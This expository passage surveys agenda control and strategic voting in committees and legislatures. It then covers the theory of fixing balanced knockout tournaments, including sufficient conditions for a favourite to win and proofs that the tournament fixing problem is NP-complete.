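Barberà and Gerber asked whether a different quota would give the chair less influence over the result. In their model, an earlier option defeats a later one only if its votes reach the quota. Otherwise the later one stays, like a status quo. They found that both procedures give the same result under every order exactly when there is a generalised Condorcet winner, meaning an option that reaches the quota against each rival while no rival reaches it in return. Simple majority produces such a winner for the largest number of preference profiles. When there is no such winner, a different quota may leave the chair less influence than simple majority does.

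Their example has five voters. Two rank z over y over x, two rank y over x over z, and one ranks x over z over y. Under simple majority the three options form a cycle, and the chair of an amendment procedure can make any of them win by choosing the order. If an option needs four votes, only y's victory over x still counts, and the chair can make y or z win but not x. If it needs all five, the chair can again make any of the three win. Under the amendment procedure, unanimity always gives the chair at least as much choice as any other quota, although it may seem the most cautious rule. A single objection is enough to keep the later option in contention, so the outcome depends heavily on the order.

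Under the amendment procedure, entering late helps an option when members vote sincerely but hurts it when they look ahead. The last option then wins only if it is the Condorcet winner, because any earlier option that beats it would replace it in the shortcut. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* shows that this handicap is a defining feature of the procedure. For every set of three or more options, an amendment agenda handicaps one option in this way, while a successive agenda handicaps the last two.

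Sean Horan, who wrote that study, looks beyond the two textbook procedures because legislatures often mix them. In the US Congress, members may face two incompatible amendments to a bill. They vote on the first, then on the second if the first fails, and then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo. The votes on the amendments follow the successive pattern, and the final vote follows the amendment pattern. The status quo is at a disadvantage under this procedure, because members who look ahead will pass some version of the bill if a majority prefers at least one available version to the status quo.

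The Swiss parliament first votes between the proposals that differ least and works towards those that differ most. Some assemblies vote on a set of bylaws one at a time. With two bylaws, the four possible results (both, either one alone, or neither) form a balanced bracket, and Horan notes that this kind of agenda need not put any option at a disadvantage. He calls all of these agendas *simple*. Under a simple agenda, the winning option still wins if one member moves it up her ranking. Some plausible agendas that aren't simple lack this property.

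The chair also gains influence when she can choose among all the agenda types that common parliamentary practice allows, even when everyone looks ahead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) argued that earlier theorists had found strategic voting such a strong check on the chair partly because they considered only amendment agendas. The Banks set therefore describes the chair's limits only under amendment agendas.

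### A chair who can change the agenda as she goes

In all of these results, the chair publishes the agenda in advance and sticks to it. Real chairs can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. It isn't obvious whether this helps a chair who faces strategic voters, because she can adapt but can no longer commit to a proposal that she would rather not make when the time comes.

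Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that the chair often gains a great deal from choosing proposals as voting proceeds instead of fixing the agenda in advance. Their opening example has the same pattern of majorities as the four-option committee. Suppose v is the status quo and the chair ranks the options w, x, y, v from best to worst. With a fixed agenda, she can get x by proposing x first and y second, but she can't get w.

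Now give her three rounds and let her choose each proposal when the round begins. In the last round, she will propose whatever she likes best among the options that beat the current policy. From v she can get y, from y she can get x, and from x she can get w. Once w is in place she will leave it alone. The members can work all this out as well:

- With two rounds left, v leads to x, and y leads to w.
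- In the first round she proposes y against v. Passing y will therefore lead to w, and rejecting it will lead to x.
- Two of the three members prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

The chair proposes x in the second round and w in the third, and both pass. All three members would have preferred to keep v, but none of them has made a mistake. Voting no in the first round wouldn't preserve the status quo, because the chair has two more rounds to replace it. Every vote is in effect a vote between w and x.

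The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. For every policy except the chair's favourite, there must be another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If there are m policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and there are at least m − 1 rounds, then the chair gets her favourite in every equilibrium from any starting point if and only if this condition holds. (An equilibrium here is a set of plans that nobody has reason to abandon at any stage.)

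When the condition fails, flexibility can even leave the chair worse off. If the majorities are changed so that x beats everything, w beats y, and y beats v, a chair with a fixed agenda can leave x off the list and propose w, then y. The members accept w because rejecting it would give them y. Without the fixed agenda, they know that if v survived to the last round, she would propose x, which she prefers to y, so they hold out for x and get it.

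How often the condition holds depends on the kind of decision. In the standard spatial model it almost surely holds with three or more issues, but not generally with one or two. A chair facing a two-issue dispute may therefore gain by adding a third issue, even one already settled the way she likes. The condition also holds for any decision to which she can attach local spending or cash transfers. Three rounds are then enough under majority rule, and in equilibrium she pays nobody anything. The condition may well fail when the choice is among a short list of separate options.

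The chair benefits from several rounds of proposals, but she also needs a firm deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which members can reconsider a policy indefinitely and the chair has much less power. Ali and colleagues' model also assumes that only the chair can make proposals, which seems its most demanding assumption for an ordinary committee. Where that assumption holds, voters' foresight does little to limit her power. Studies that find unusual influence among the chairs of congressional committees fit this conclusion, though that influence could have other sources.

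### Taking the proposals away from the chair

If the monopoly on proposals is the problem, one remedy is to let other members make proposals. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, study a procedure in which a randomly chosen member makes the proposal in each round, and the group votes between it and the previous winner. Their model assumes a single issue and that everyone knows how the members' ideal points are distributed.

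Suppose the members' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that the median is 50, and there are two rounds. The first proposer's ideal is 60. If she gets 60 adopted, the second proposer may want something lower and can move the policy as far as 40, because the median member likes 40 just as much as 60 and ties go to the new proposal. If the first proposer chooses 50 instead, nobody can move it. In the model, her loss is the squared distance between the final policy and her ideal point. Her average loss is about 187 if she proposes 60 and 100 if she proposes 50, so she proposes the median even though she is purely self-interested.

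Gersbach and Valkanova show that, under fairly mild conditions on the distribution, every proposer before the last round does the same unless her own ideal is extreme. Two rounds are enough if the preferences are sufficiently balanced, or if the initial status quo or the first proposer is not extreme. Sincere and strategic voting then produce the same winners, so the procedure doesn't rely on sophisticated members.

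On the same line, with the status quo at 20 and her own ideal at 79, a permanent chair could propose 79 and the median member would accept it. Random proposers remove that advantage. But with a single issue the median is a Condorcet winner, so a committee can't use the result to deal with cycles, which give the chair most of her power in the other models. Opening up the agenda doesn't remove cycles. According to Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, when members build an amendment agenda strategically, the possible outcomes are again the Banks set.

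### Do real voters look ahead?

Backward induction requires voters to know the agenda, know one another's preferences, and trust one another to reason correctly at every later stage. If they are unsure about the preferences, some of the guarantees fail. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* shows that a Condorcet winner can then lose even when nearly everyone on the committee ranks it first.

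Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt tested such voting in the laboratory in 1989, using agendas on which sincere and strategic voting would produce different winners. Their committees mostly began by voting sincerely, and strategic voting became common only after a group had repeated the same agenda with the same preferences several times. The sincere model is therefore a reasonable guess for a one-off meeting like the flying club's, but a worse one for a legislature that uses the same procedure every week. Even in a legislature, preferences change from bill to bill, so members don't get the exact repetition that Eckel and Holt's subjects had.

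Members may also react to a chair in ways that backward induction leaves out. In *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) had committees vote on a sequence of separate bills. Members who repay favours can trade votes without a binding agreement, which gives the chair new ways to exploit the voting order, but they may also punish a chair who manipulates it.

Evidence from legislatures is mixed. Bredereck and colleagues cite Enelow and Koehler, who concluded that strategic voting does occur in the US Congress and that the way members use amendments encourages it. They also cite Rasch, who found that successful insincere voting was very rare in the Norwegian parliament. Members may still look ahead even where such votes are rare, because a chair who expects strategic voting may propose only options that would also win under sincere voting. The outcome is then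 the same under both kinds of voting. In the three-round example above, the same proposals pass by two votes to one whether or not members look ahead. Only the names on the winning side differ, and an observer would need to know the members' true preferences to interpret them.

The Powell amendment shows how much this matters. In 1956 the US House of Representatives debated a bill to fund school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, moved to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. The political scientist William Riker argued that the House's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred the original bill to no bill, no bill to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original. He thought Republicans who opposed school aid voted for the amendment to turn southern Democrats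 against the bill.

If Riker was right about the cycle, the supporters of school aid could have saved the original bill by voting the amendment down. Many voted for the amendment anyway. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle later suggested that northern members would have struggled to explain a vote against desegregation to their constituents. Members may therefore foresee exactly where a vote leads and still be unable to vote strategically. Krehbiel and Rivers, however, re-examined the case in 1990 and doubted that members had voted strategically. John Gilmour argued in 2001 that the original bill never had a majority. If so, there was no cycle, and the bill would have failed even without the amendment.

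The German parliament's choice between Bonn and Berlin raises a similar difficulty. On 20 June 1991 its members first rejected, by a wide margin, a compromise that would have put parliament in Berlin and kept the government in Bonn. Later that day they chose Berlin over Bonn by 338 votes to 320. In a 1993 article, Wolfgang Leininger reconstructed members' rankings to examine how far the result depended on the procedure. A supporter of Bonn who preferred the compromise to Berlin, and who foresaw the final vote, should have accepted the compromise. Those who rejected it may have voted sincerely, or they may have looked ahead and expected Bonn to win, an easy mistake when ten members changing sides would have reversed the result. The recorded votes fit both explanations, and anyone reconstructing the rankings has to infer second and third choices that members never had to state in full.

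## Which players can be made to win a balanced bracket

When all results are fixed, a chair who can order the options freely can make any member of the top cycle win. An organiser who must use a balanced bracket has less power, and nobody has found a comparably simple description of which players she can make win. The tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some draw makes her favourite player, f, the champion. She knows the result of every possible match and can put any player on any leaf of the bracket. The number of players, n, is a power of two, so the champion needs log₂ n wins.

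Researchers have looked for properties of f that guarantee there is a draw in which f wins. Most of their proofs build this draw one round at a time, so an organiser could follow the same steps.

### The bracket as a tree of victories

Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, redraws a finished bracket as a tree with the champion at the top and, below each player, the players they beat. In an eight-player bracket, the champion has three players directly below. The one who lost to the champion in the first round has nobody below. The one who lost in the second round had already won a match and so heads a group of two, including themselves. The beaten finalist won the other half of the draw and heads a group of four. In a larger bracket of n players, the group sizes keep doubling, up to n/2 for the beaten finalist.

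Computer scientists call this shape a *binomial tree*. A match joins two such trees of equal size into one of twice the size, with the winner at the top. The organiser can therefore make f win if and only if the tournament graph contains a binomial tree that has f at the top and includes every player exactly once.

A favourite f can win a balanced bracket of n players only if f can beat at least log₂ n of them, one in each round. One of those players must also be able to beat at least log₂ n − 1 others to reach the final. Finally, a chain of at most log₂ n wins must link f to every other player, because each of them loses either to f or to someone who is knocked out in a later round, and there are only log₂ n rounds.

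A king passes the last test easily in any field of four or more but may have too few wins to pass the first.

### Kings who beat half the field

Vassilevska Williams proved that a king who beats at least n/2 players always has a winning draw. Call the players f beats *helpers* and the players who beat f *rivals*. The organiser arranges the first round as follows:

1. She pairs helpers with rivals they beat until she can add no more such pairs.
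2. She gives f one of the remaining helpers.
3. She pairs the remaining rivals with each other and the remaining helpers with each other. If one of each is left over, they play each other.

A helper is always left for f, because helpers outnumber rivals. If a rival survives the round, any helper who beats that rival must have had a match in step 1, since otherwise the organiser could have added the pair. That helper won and is still in the tournament, so f is still a king. At least n/4 helpers survive, which is half of the n/2 players left. The organiser can therefore repeat the three steps until f wins.

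Suppose f beats a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ but loses to b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose also that a₁ beats b₁, b₂ and b₃, while a₂, a₃ and a₄ lose to all three. In the first round, a₁ plays b₁, b₂ plays b₃, f plays a₂, and a₃ plays a₄. In the second round, a₁ beats the winner of b₂ against b₃, and f beats the winner of a₃ against a₄. f then beats a₁ in the final.

With one fewer helper, f can be left without a winning draw. If a₄ is replaced by a fourth rival, who also loses to a₁ and beats a₂ and a₃, the rivals lose only to a₁ and to each other. At least two of the four survive the first round and at least one survives the second, so f can at best reach the final and lose to a rival. Vassilevska Williams gives a similar example for larger brackets, so n/2 is the lowest number of wins that guarantees every king a winning draw. Kim and Williams (2015) proved in *Fixing Tournaments for Kings, Chokers, and More*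 that deciding whether a king with fewer wins has a winning draw is NP-hard, even for kings who beat a quarter of the field.

Many players meet the condition, including the league winner. The average player wins (n − 1)/2 matches, so when n is even, whoever has the most wins has at least n/2, and is also a king. An organiser can therefore always arrange a knockout that the league winner wins, if matches have the same results as in the league. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, showed that this is also true of the top player in any ranking that contradicts as few results as possible.

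*Rigging Tournament Brackets for Weaker Players*, by Stanton and Vassilevska Williams, gives an example in which players well below the top can be made to win. At first, 128 players have a strict order of strength and each beats everyone below, so only the strongest can win. If 64 of the 8,128 results are reversed, so that each player in the bottom half beats a different player in the top half, the top 63 players are all kings who beat at least half the field, and the organiser can make any of them win. She needs full control of the draw, because according to *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022), the guarantee fails once the rules keep top players apart.

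### Favourites with fewer wins

A player who beats less than half the field is still guaranteed to have a winning bracket if the rivals are weak enough. Vassilevska Williams proved that a player f can win some balanced bracket whenever no rival has more wins than f. This condition can hold even when f beats only about n/3 of the n players.

Her proof builds the binomial tree directly. Let f have h helpers. Each rival beats f, and may also beat some other rivals and some helpers. If a rival has at most h wins in total, that rival loses to more helpers than the number of rivals he or she beats. This surplus lets the organiser place all the rivals in binomial trees with helpers at the top. Any helpers left over form trees of their own. Whenever two trees have the same size, the organiser joins them with a match between their top helpers, much as two 1s carry in binary addition. The trees contain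 n − 1 players in total, and n − 1 = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + n/2, so the organiser ends up with one tree of each of these sizes. Player f then beats the helper at the top of each tree, from the smallest to the largest.

A *superking* can have far fewer wins. Every player who beats a superking loses to at least log₂ n of the players the superking beats. Suppose f beats only ten players in a field of 1,024, but each of those ten beats all 1,013 others. The organizer can arrange the bracket so that f plays one of the ten in every round while the rest of the ten eliminate players who would beat f. In the final, f beats the last of the ten.

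The general proof works the same way. In each round f eliminates one helper, and the organiser pairs the other helpers with rivals they beat until no such pairs remain. Every helper who beats a surviving rival also survives, except perhaps the one who met f. Each surviving rival therefore loses to at least log₂ n − 1 surviving helpers. The field now has n/2 players, and log₂ n − 1 = log₂(n/2), so f is still a superking.

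Stanton and Vassilevska Williams (2011) show in *Manipulating Stochastically Generated Single-Elimination Tournaments for Nearly All Players* that a king f can always be made to win if f has more wins than there are rivals with more wins than f. This single condition covers both the king who beats half the field and the favourite without stronger rivals.

It follows that any king in the top third of the league table has a winning draw. Suppose K players have more wins than f. Among the other n − K players, including f, at least one must win (n − K − 1)/2 or more matches against the rest of that group. Since f has at least as many wins as anyone in the group, f has at least that many too. This is more than K whenever K is at most n/3 − 1. In a field of 64, the result holds if up to 20 players have more wins than f.

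Kim and colleagues then showed that an organiser can mix these conditions. A king with h wins has a winning draw if she can sort the rivals into three groups:

- fewer than h rivals who can be as strong as they like
- rivals who each lose to at least log₂ n helpers
- rivals who each have at most h wins.

For example, suppose f is a king who beats 20 players, the helpers, in a field of 64 and loses to the other 43. The 19 most awkward of these rivals need not meet any further condition, but each of the other 24 must lose to at least six helpers or have at most 20 wins. In each round the organiser uses the helpers against the unrestricted group first and then against the other rivals, always keeping one helper for f to play. The unrestricted group shrinks by at least half in each round and the helpers by at most half, so the helpers continue to outnumber that group.

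This is the broadest of the guarantees for kings. It covers enough cases that every player is likely to have a winning draw in a large random tournament with occasional upsets. The condition is only sufficient, so a player who doesn't meet it may still have a winning draw.

### Players who are three steps away

A player doesn't have to be a king to win. Kim and colleagues constructed tournament graphs in which hardly any of the kings can win and hardly any of the possible winners are kings. Player x beats y and everyone in a large group B. Player y beats everyone in B and in a small group A. Everyone in B beats everyone in A, and everyone in A beats x. The members of A are kings, but if there are fewer than log₂ n of them, they beat too few players to win the tournament. The members of B are not kings, because they can reach y only through a member of A and then x. But if B is large and its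 members are evenly matched, the organiser can make any of them win by having x eliminate y in the first round and a member of A eliminate x in the second.

The members of B are *3-kings*, players who can reach everyone else through a chain of at most three wins. Unlike a king, a 3-king can beat almost everyone and still have no winning draw. In an example from Kim and Williams, the 3-king f beats everyone except b and c. Only a beats b, only b beats c, and a beats only b.

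For f to win, b must eliminate c, and a must then eliminate b. But a loses to everyone except b. If a plays b in the first round, b is eliminated and nobody left can beat c, so c wins. If a plays anyone else, a is eliminated and nobody left can beat b, so b wins. Therefore f can't win under any draw, even if f can beat a million other players.

If a could beat one more helper, f could win any bracket of eight or more players. a would beat that helper in the first round while b eliminated c, and a would then eliminate b in the second. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) shows that if f has any winning draw, f has one in which at least one rival goes out in every round until none are left, so the organiser can always aim for this kind of schedule.

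Kim and Williams also gave conditions meant to guarantee that a 3-king has a winning draw. A rival is *near* if some helper beats them and *far* if only other rivals do. Player f must beat at least a third of the field, no near rival may have more wins than f, and each far rival must lose to a different near rival. The near rivals can then eliminate all the far ones in the first round. The failed favourite above misses the second condition by one win, since b has n − 2 wins and f has n − 3.

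Kim and colleagues give another set of conditions under which f can win: f beats at least half the field, every helper beats every near rival, and there are at least as many near rivals as far ones. They call the second condition very strong, but the theorem fails without it.

### A counterexample with eight players

The proof of the 2015 theorem on 3-kings relies on a lemma about kings. Let h be the number of helpers, and let k be the largest number of matches the organiser can arrange at once in which helpers beat rivals. The lemma promises a king a winning draw whenever h + k is more than n/2. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods*, found a tournament graph in which it fails:

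| Player | Beats |
| --- | --- |
| f | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| a₁ | a₂, a₃, b₃, b₄ |
| a₂ | a₃, b₂ |
| a₃ | b₁ |
| b₁ | f, a₁, a₂, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| b₂ | f, a₁, a₃, b₃, b₄ |
| b₃ | f, a₂, a₃, b₄ |
| b₄ | f, a₂, a₃ |

Every rival loses to some helper, so f is a king. All three helpers can beat rivals at the same time, with a₁ against b₃, a₂ against b₂, and a₃ against b₁, so h + k is 6, more than the 4 that the lemma requires.

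But f needs three wins and beats only three players, so f must meet all the helpers. One loses to f in the first round. Another beats a rival in the first round and loses to f in the second. The third must come through the other half of the draw, which contains the three remaining rivals. Neither a₂ nor a₃ can do that, because each beats only one rival. The finalist would have to be a₁, which leaves two ways to arrange f's half:

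| First round in f's half | f's second match | Other half | Winner of other half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f–a₃ and a₂–b₂ | f–a₂ | a₁, b₁, b₃, b₄ | b₁ |
| f–a₂ and a₃–b₁ | f–a₃ | a₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | b₂ |

In the first case b₁ beats everyone else in the other half, and in the second b₂ does. Either way, f loses the final.

The lemma's method is to play all k helper–rival matches in the first round. Here those matches use up every helper, so f has to play b₄ and loses. The method works if at least one helper is left over for f. The counterexample leaves a gap in the published proof of the theorem on 3-kings but doesn't disprove the theorem.

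Liu and colleagues had wanted to use the lemma to prove a theorem of their own, but they then proved the theorem without it. The theorem covers kings whose helpers have no cycles among themselves and whose rivals have none among themselves, so each group has a strict order of strength. Such a king has a winning draw if every rival has fewer than twice as many wins as f.

The difficulty again arises when the helper–rival matches could use up all the helpers. The condition on wins ensures that the organiser can still leave one for f to play. Either every rival also loses to some other helper, or only one rival doesn't, and the strongest rival can eliminate that player in the first round. Player f is then a king who beats at least half of the remaining field, so the rest of the draw follows from the 2010 theorem.

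The limit can't be relaxed even to "at most twice". In the counterexample, b₁ has six wins, exactly twice as many as f. For a counterexample of any larger size, Liu and colleagues use the graph in which one helper beats all n/2 rivals and the other helpers lose to all of them. The strongest rival in that graph has n − 2 wins, which is again exactly twice f's n/2 − 1.

They also proved a theorem for favourites who need not be kings, again assuming a strict order within each group. If nobody beats everyone, f beats at least a third of the field, and no rival has more wins than f has losses, then f can win. The strongest rival reaches that limit by beating f and all the other rivals, so it must lose to every helper. The second-strongest can beat at most one helper, the third at most two, and so on. The organiser therefore does best to let the strong rivals eliminate the weak ones, because the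 helpers can beat the strong ones.

### Electorates in which anyone can win

When votes decide the matches, there can be small electorates for which the organiser can make any candidate win by choosing the bracket. De Baets and De Santis extended their example of eight candidates and nine voters to every larger number of candidates that is a power of two. For 2^r candidates, with r at least 3, they need only 4r − 3 voters: 13 for 16 candidates, 25 for 128 and 37 for 1,024.

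One construction doubles the field by adding a second copy of the tournament graph, with the candidates' numbers continuing from the first copy. A candidate from the first copy beats one from the second if their numbers are both odd or both even, and loses otherwise. To make a chosen candidate win, the organiser puts each copy in its own half of the draw. She arranges one half so that the chosen candidate wins it, and the other so that the winner is someone the chosen candidate beats. She can do both because every candidate can win within their own copy.

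Each doubling takes only four more voters. Two produce the first copy's victories over the second, and two produce the second copy's victories over the first. Each pair's votes cancel out in all other matches. With 16 or more candidates, any candidate can still be made to win even if the rules keep two particular candidates apart until the final.

Each match is decided by only one or three votes, so one voter changing her mind could reverse a result. De Baets and De Santis also consider larger electorates of random size, in which each voter picks one of the rankings from the construction at random. With eight candidates, an average of 394 voters is enough to reproduce the whole graph with a probability of at least 99%. They admit that expecting one voter to rank a huge number of candidates is unnatural.

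## Why finding a winning bracket is hard in general

The guarantees for kings and other strong players don't apply to every player an organiser might favour. For the rest, she has to search for a winning draw, and if no fast search method exists, the difficulty might stop her from rigging the tournament. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed this kind of protection against dishonest voters. They described a voting rule under which the winner is quick to compute, but deciding whether a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences is NP-complete, even if she knows everyone else's preferences.

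In 1992 they extended the idea to *control*, in which the chair tries to change the result by altering how the election runs, for example by adding candidates or removing voters. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, explains the terms that researchers now use. A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if that control can't change the result, *vulnerable* if it can and the chair can quickly compute how, and *resistant* if it can but computing how is NP-hard. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the chair can easily work out how many voters to remove to make the current winner lose, but working out which spoiler candidates to add to make a given candidate win is NP-hard.

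A knockout is vulnerable if the organiser may choose any tree, because she can quickly find a path of victories and turn it into a ladder. For balanced brackets, the question stayed open for years. Vu and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard when some matches are coin tosses, and Vassilevska Williams proved it NP-hard when the rules forbid certain matches. The case with fixed results and no forbidden matches was still open when Walsh wrote his survey. In 2014 Aziz, Gaspers, Walsh and colleagues proved that this case, known as the tournament fixing problem, is NP-complete. The expanded version, *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*, lists ten earlier works that had posed the question.

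### From a logic puzzle to a bracket

The proof converts each instance of a known NP-hard problem into a tournament in which the favourite has a winning draw exactly when that instance has a solution.

The puzzle is 3SAT, the one from the proof about the Banks set, in which the solver has to choose which statements are true. Each condition, or *clause*, offers up to three alternatives and holds if at least one of them is true. Aziz and colleagues use a version, still NP-hard, in which each statement appears at most twice and its negation at most twice. Here is a small example with two statements, p and q, and only two alternatives in each clause:

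- p or q
- not p or q
- p or not q

The only solution is to make both statements true.

The number of players is the smallest power of two that is at least 32 times the number of statements, so two statements need 64 players. There is one captain for every 16 players, and the first captain is the favourite. Because of the results among the captains, the favourite can win only if each captain wins a separate 16-player section of the draw, which takes four rounds. The results among the other players allow this only if the puzzle has a solution.

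### Getting every captain to round five

Aziz and colleagues line up the captains by a process they call spawning. The line starts with only the favourite. At each step, every captain in the line spawns a new one immediately to their right, until there are enough captains. Each captain beats the captains they spawned. In any other pair, the captain further to the right wins.

With four captains, m₁ first spawns m₃. Then m₁ spawns m₂, and m₃ spawns m₄. The results are:

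| Captain | Beats these captains |
| --- | --- |
| m₁ | m₂, m₃ |
| m₂ | none |
| m₃ | m₂, m₄ |
| m₄ | m₁, m₂ |

Each captain also beats exactly four players who are not captains. The favourite m₁ can therefore beat only six players, and a champion needs six wins in a field of 64, so m₁ has to play all six. Captain m₃ could also beat m₂, but m₂ has to lose to m₁. This leaves m₃ with five wins it can use, the number a runner-up needs.

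Aziz and colleagues apply this reasoning along the line to show that, for the favourite to win, every captain must reach round five and eventually lose to the captain who spawned them. In the example, m₁ beats m₂ and m₃ beats m₄ in round five, and m₁ beats m₃ in the final.

### Two players too many, two too few

Each statement in the puzzle has a *choice group* of 18 players. The group for p contains a captain, three players labelled "p", three labelled "not p", and eleven others. The captain's section has room for only 16 of them, so two must go elsewhere.

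To win four matches, the captain has to beat the players who head parts of the section with one, two, four and eight players. The same two players always head the parts of one and two. The parts of four and eight go to a pair of leaders, one for "p" and one for "not p", and the organiser chooses which leader gets which part. A leader's supporting players can beat only players with the matching label. The leader of the part of eight needs all three players with that leader's label, while the leader of the part of four needs only one, so the two players left over always share the label of the leader of the part of four. If that label is "p", the organiser has in effect made p true, and if it is "not p", she has made p false.

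The leftover players go to the *clause groups*, which have only 14 players each. Each clause group includes two clause players, who must both win their first-round matches for the captain to get through. They can't beat anyone available in their own group, so each needs to face a leftover player from a choice group. A clause player can beat a labelled player only if the label is one of the alternatives in the clause. When there are fewer clauses than places, the remaining clause players can beat any labelled player.

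In the example, two choice groups supply four leftover players and two clause groups have four places to fill. With both statements true, the leftover players are two labelled "p" and two labelled "q", and the organiser can place them like this:

| Clause | Labels its player can beat | Leftover player used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p or q | p, q | p |
| not p or q | not p, q | q |
| p or not q | p, not q | p |
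| no clause | any | q |

All four captains get through, and the favourite wins. If the organiser makes q false instead, she has two players labelled "p" and two labelled "not q". The clause player for "not p or q" can't beat any of them, so one captain goes out and the favourite loses.

Adding a fourth clause, "not p or not q", leaves the puzzle with no solution, because every combination of true and false breaks one of the four clauses. In the tournament, the player in the unused place now represents the new clause and can no longer beat anyone labelled "p" or "q". This reverses only six of the 2,016 results, but the favourite can no longer win under any of the roughly 1.4 × 10^70 possible draws.

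The leftover players never run out because a true alternative supplies two players and appears in at most two clauses. Larger puzzles sometimes also need filler groups of exactly 16 players, each with a captain who can always win.

By McGarvey's theorem, every tournament graph matches the majority preferences of some electorate, so the proof also covers committees that vote in a balanced bracket. A chair who knows every ballot faces the same NP-complete problem.

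A proof took a long time to find, even though many NP-hard problems already concern graphs. In *Topics in Fixing Knockout Tournaments*, Konicki (2019) explains why some natural attempts fail. Suppose we start from the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If each of the 300 had to win a separate match for every friendship in the group, each would need 299 wins, and a balanced bracket with 299 rounds has 2^299 players. A small enough translation must exist, because the Facebook problem can be turned into 3SAT and the result into a tournament, but Konicki found no direct one. In 3SAT, one true alternative is enough to satisfy a clause, and the tournament used in the proof can test this within four rounds.

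### Approximate answers

Aziz and colleagues show that, when results are uncertain, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a draw that gives the organiser's favourite any fixed fraction of the best possible chance of winning, however small, unless P = NP. The proof uses the special case where all results are fixed, so each draw gives the favourite a chance of either 0 or 1. A method that guaranteed any fraction of the best chance would then have to find a winning draw whenever one existed, and so would solve the original problem.

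Estimating how many draws a player wins is also hard. The share of draws that a player wins is a natural measure of strength, because it equals the player's chance of winning in a random draw. A fast randomised method that reliably came within, say, 10% of the true number would show whether the player has any winning draw. Deciding that is NP-complete, so no such method exists unless randomised methods can solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

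An organiser can still generate 10,000 random draws and play them out on paper, which would usually estimate the share of winning draws to within about one percentage point. But if only one draw in a billion billion works, her sample will almost certainly contain no winning draws, so she can't tell whether one exists.

### Stronger favourites

The favourite in the original proof beats only log₂ n players, the fewest with which anyone can win. But the problem stays hard for much stronger favourites. Kim and Williams proved this for kings who beat a quarter of the field by adding players to an existing tournament. In the 64-player case, they would add 192:

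- a new favourite, who beats the old favourite, the ally and the weak players
- an ally, who loses only to the new favourite
- 127 strong players, who beat everyone outside their group except the ally
- 63 weak players, who beat only the old favourite and some of each other.

The new favourite is a king, because it beats the ally and the ally beats everyone else. It beats 65 of the other 255 players in total. Only the ally can eliminate the last of the strong players, so the ally and the 127 strong players must fill one half of the draw. The other half contains the new favourite, the weak players and the original 64. The new favourite can beat only one of the original players, the old favourite, so the old favourite must win a bracket made up of exactly those 64. Finding a winning bracket for the new favourite therefore requires solving the original problem.

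A king who beats half the field always has a winning draw, so the change from guaranteed success to NP-hardness happens somewhere between a quarter and a half of the field. A favourite also always has a winning draw if no rival has more wins, but Kim and Williams found that the problem is NP-hard if rivals may have even 1% more.

If the favourite needn't be a king, the problem can be hard even when the favourite beats most of the field. Liu and colleagues built hard cases in which the favourite beats one player fewer than three quarters of the field. In these cases, only one helper can beat any of the rivals, and that helper can beat only one of them. That rival must first win a bracket against all the other rivals, and the results among the rivals can copy those of any tournament the organiser might want to fix. Liu and colleagues also proved that the problem remains NP-complete when the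 helpers and the rivals are each strictly ordered by strength, so the results between the two groups are enough to make it hard.

### A second chance for losers

In a *double-elimination* tournament, players who lose in the main bracket move to a losers' bracket, and the winners of the two brackets meet in a final. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some seeding makes the organiser's favourite win is still NP-complete in this format, even though the favourite can survive one defeat. This holds whatever rules determine where the losers go.

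The construction takes a hard tournament with favourite f and adds an equal number of newcomers. The strongest newcomer, z, beats everyone except f. The other newcomers beat all the original players, including f. In an ordinary knockout, f can win only if the original players fill one half of the draw, f wins that half, and z wins the other.

If f wins the main bracket, z wins the losers' bracket and then loses the final to f. If f loses in the main bracket, a newcomer wins it. f would lose the final to any newcomer except z, and if z wins the main bracket, another newcomer wins the losers' bracket, so f never reaches the final. The second chance therefore doesn't help f, and the organiser still has to solve the original problem. The problem also remains NP-complete under some rules that keep top players apart, according to *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*.

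### What a worst-case proof means for one tournament

Finding a winning bracket is hard even when the organiser knows the result of every possible match, as the proof assumes. The general problem with uncertain results is no easier, because it includes fixed results as a special case.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* points out that the construction needs at most 64 players per statement, so the number of players grows at most in proportion to the number of statements. Many computer scientists assume that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of statements, which is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it is correct, any algorithm for fixing a tournament must take time that grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case.

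But the proof gives little reason to think that finding a winning bracket is hard in a tournament of ordinary size. With 128 players, as at Wimbledon, it can encode a puzzle with only four statements, which anyone can solve by trying sixteen combinations. A puzzle with 100 statements would need 4,096 players. Other fields of 128 players may be harder, but the proof doesn't construct any. Kim and Williams note that much of the work on guarantees assumes that real tournaments are not worst cases.

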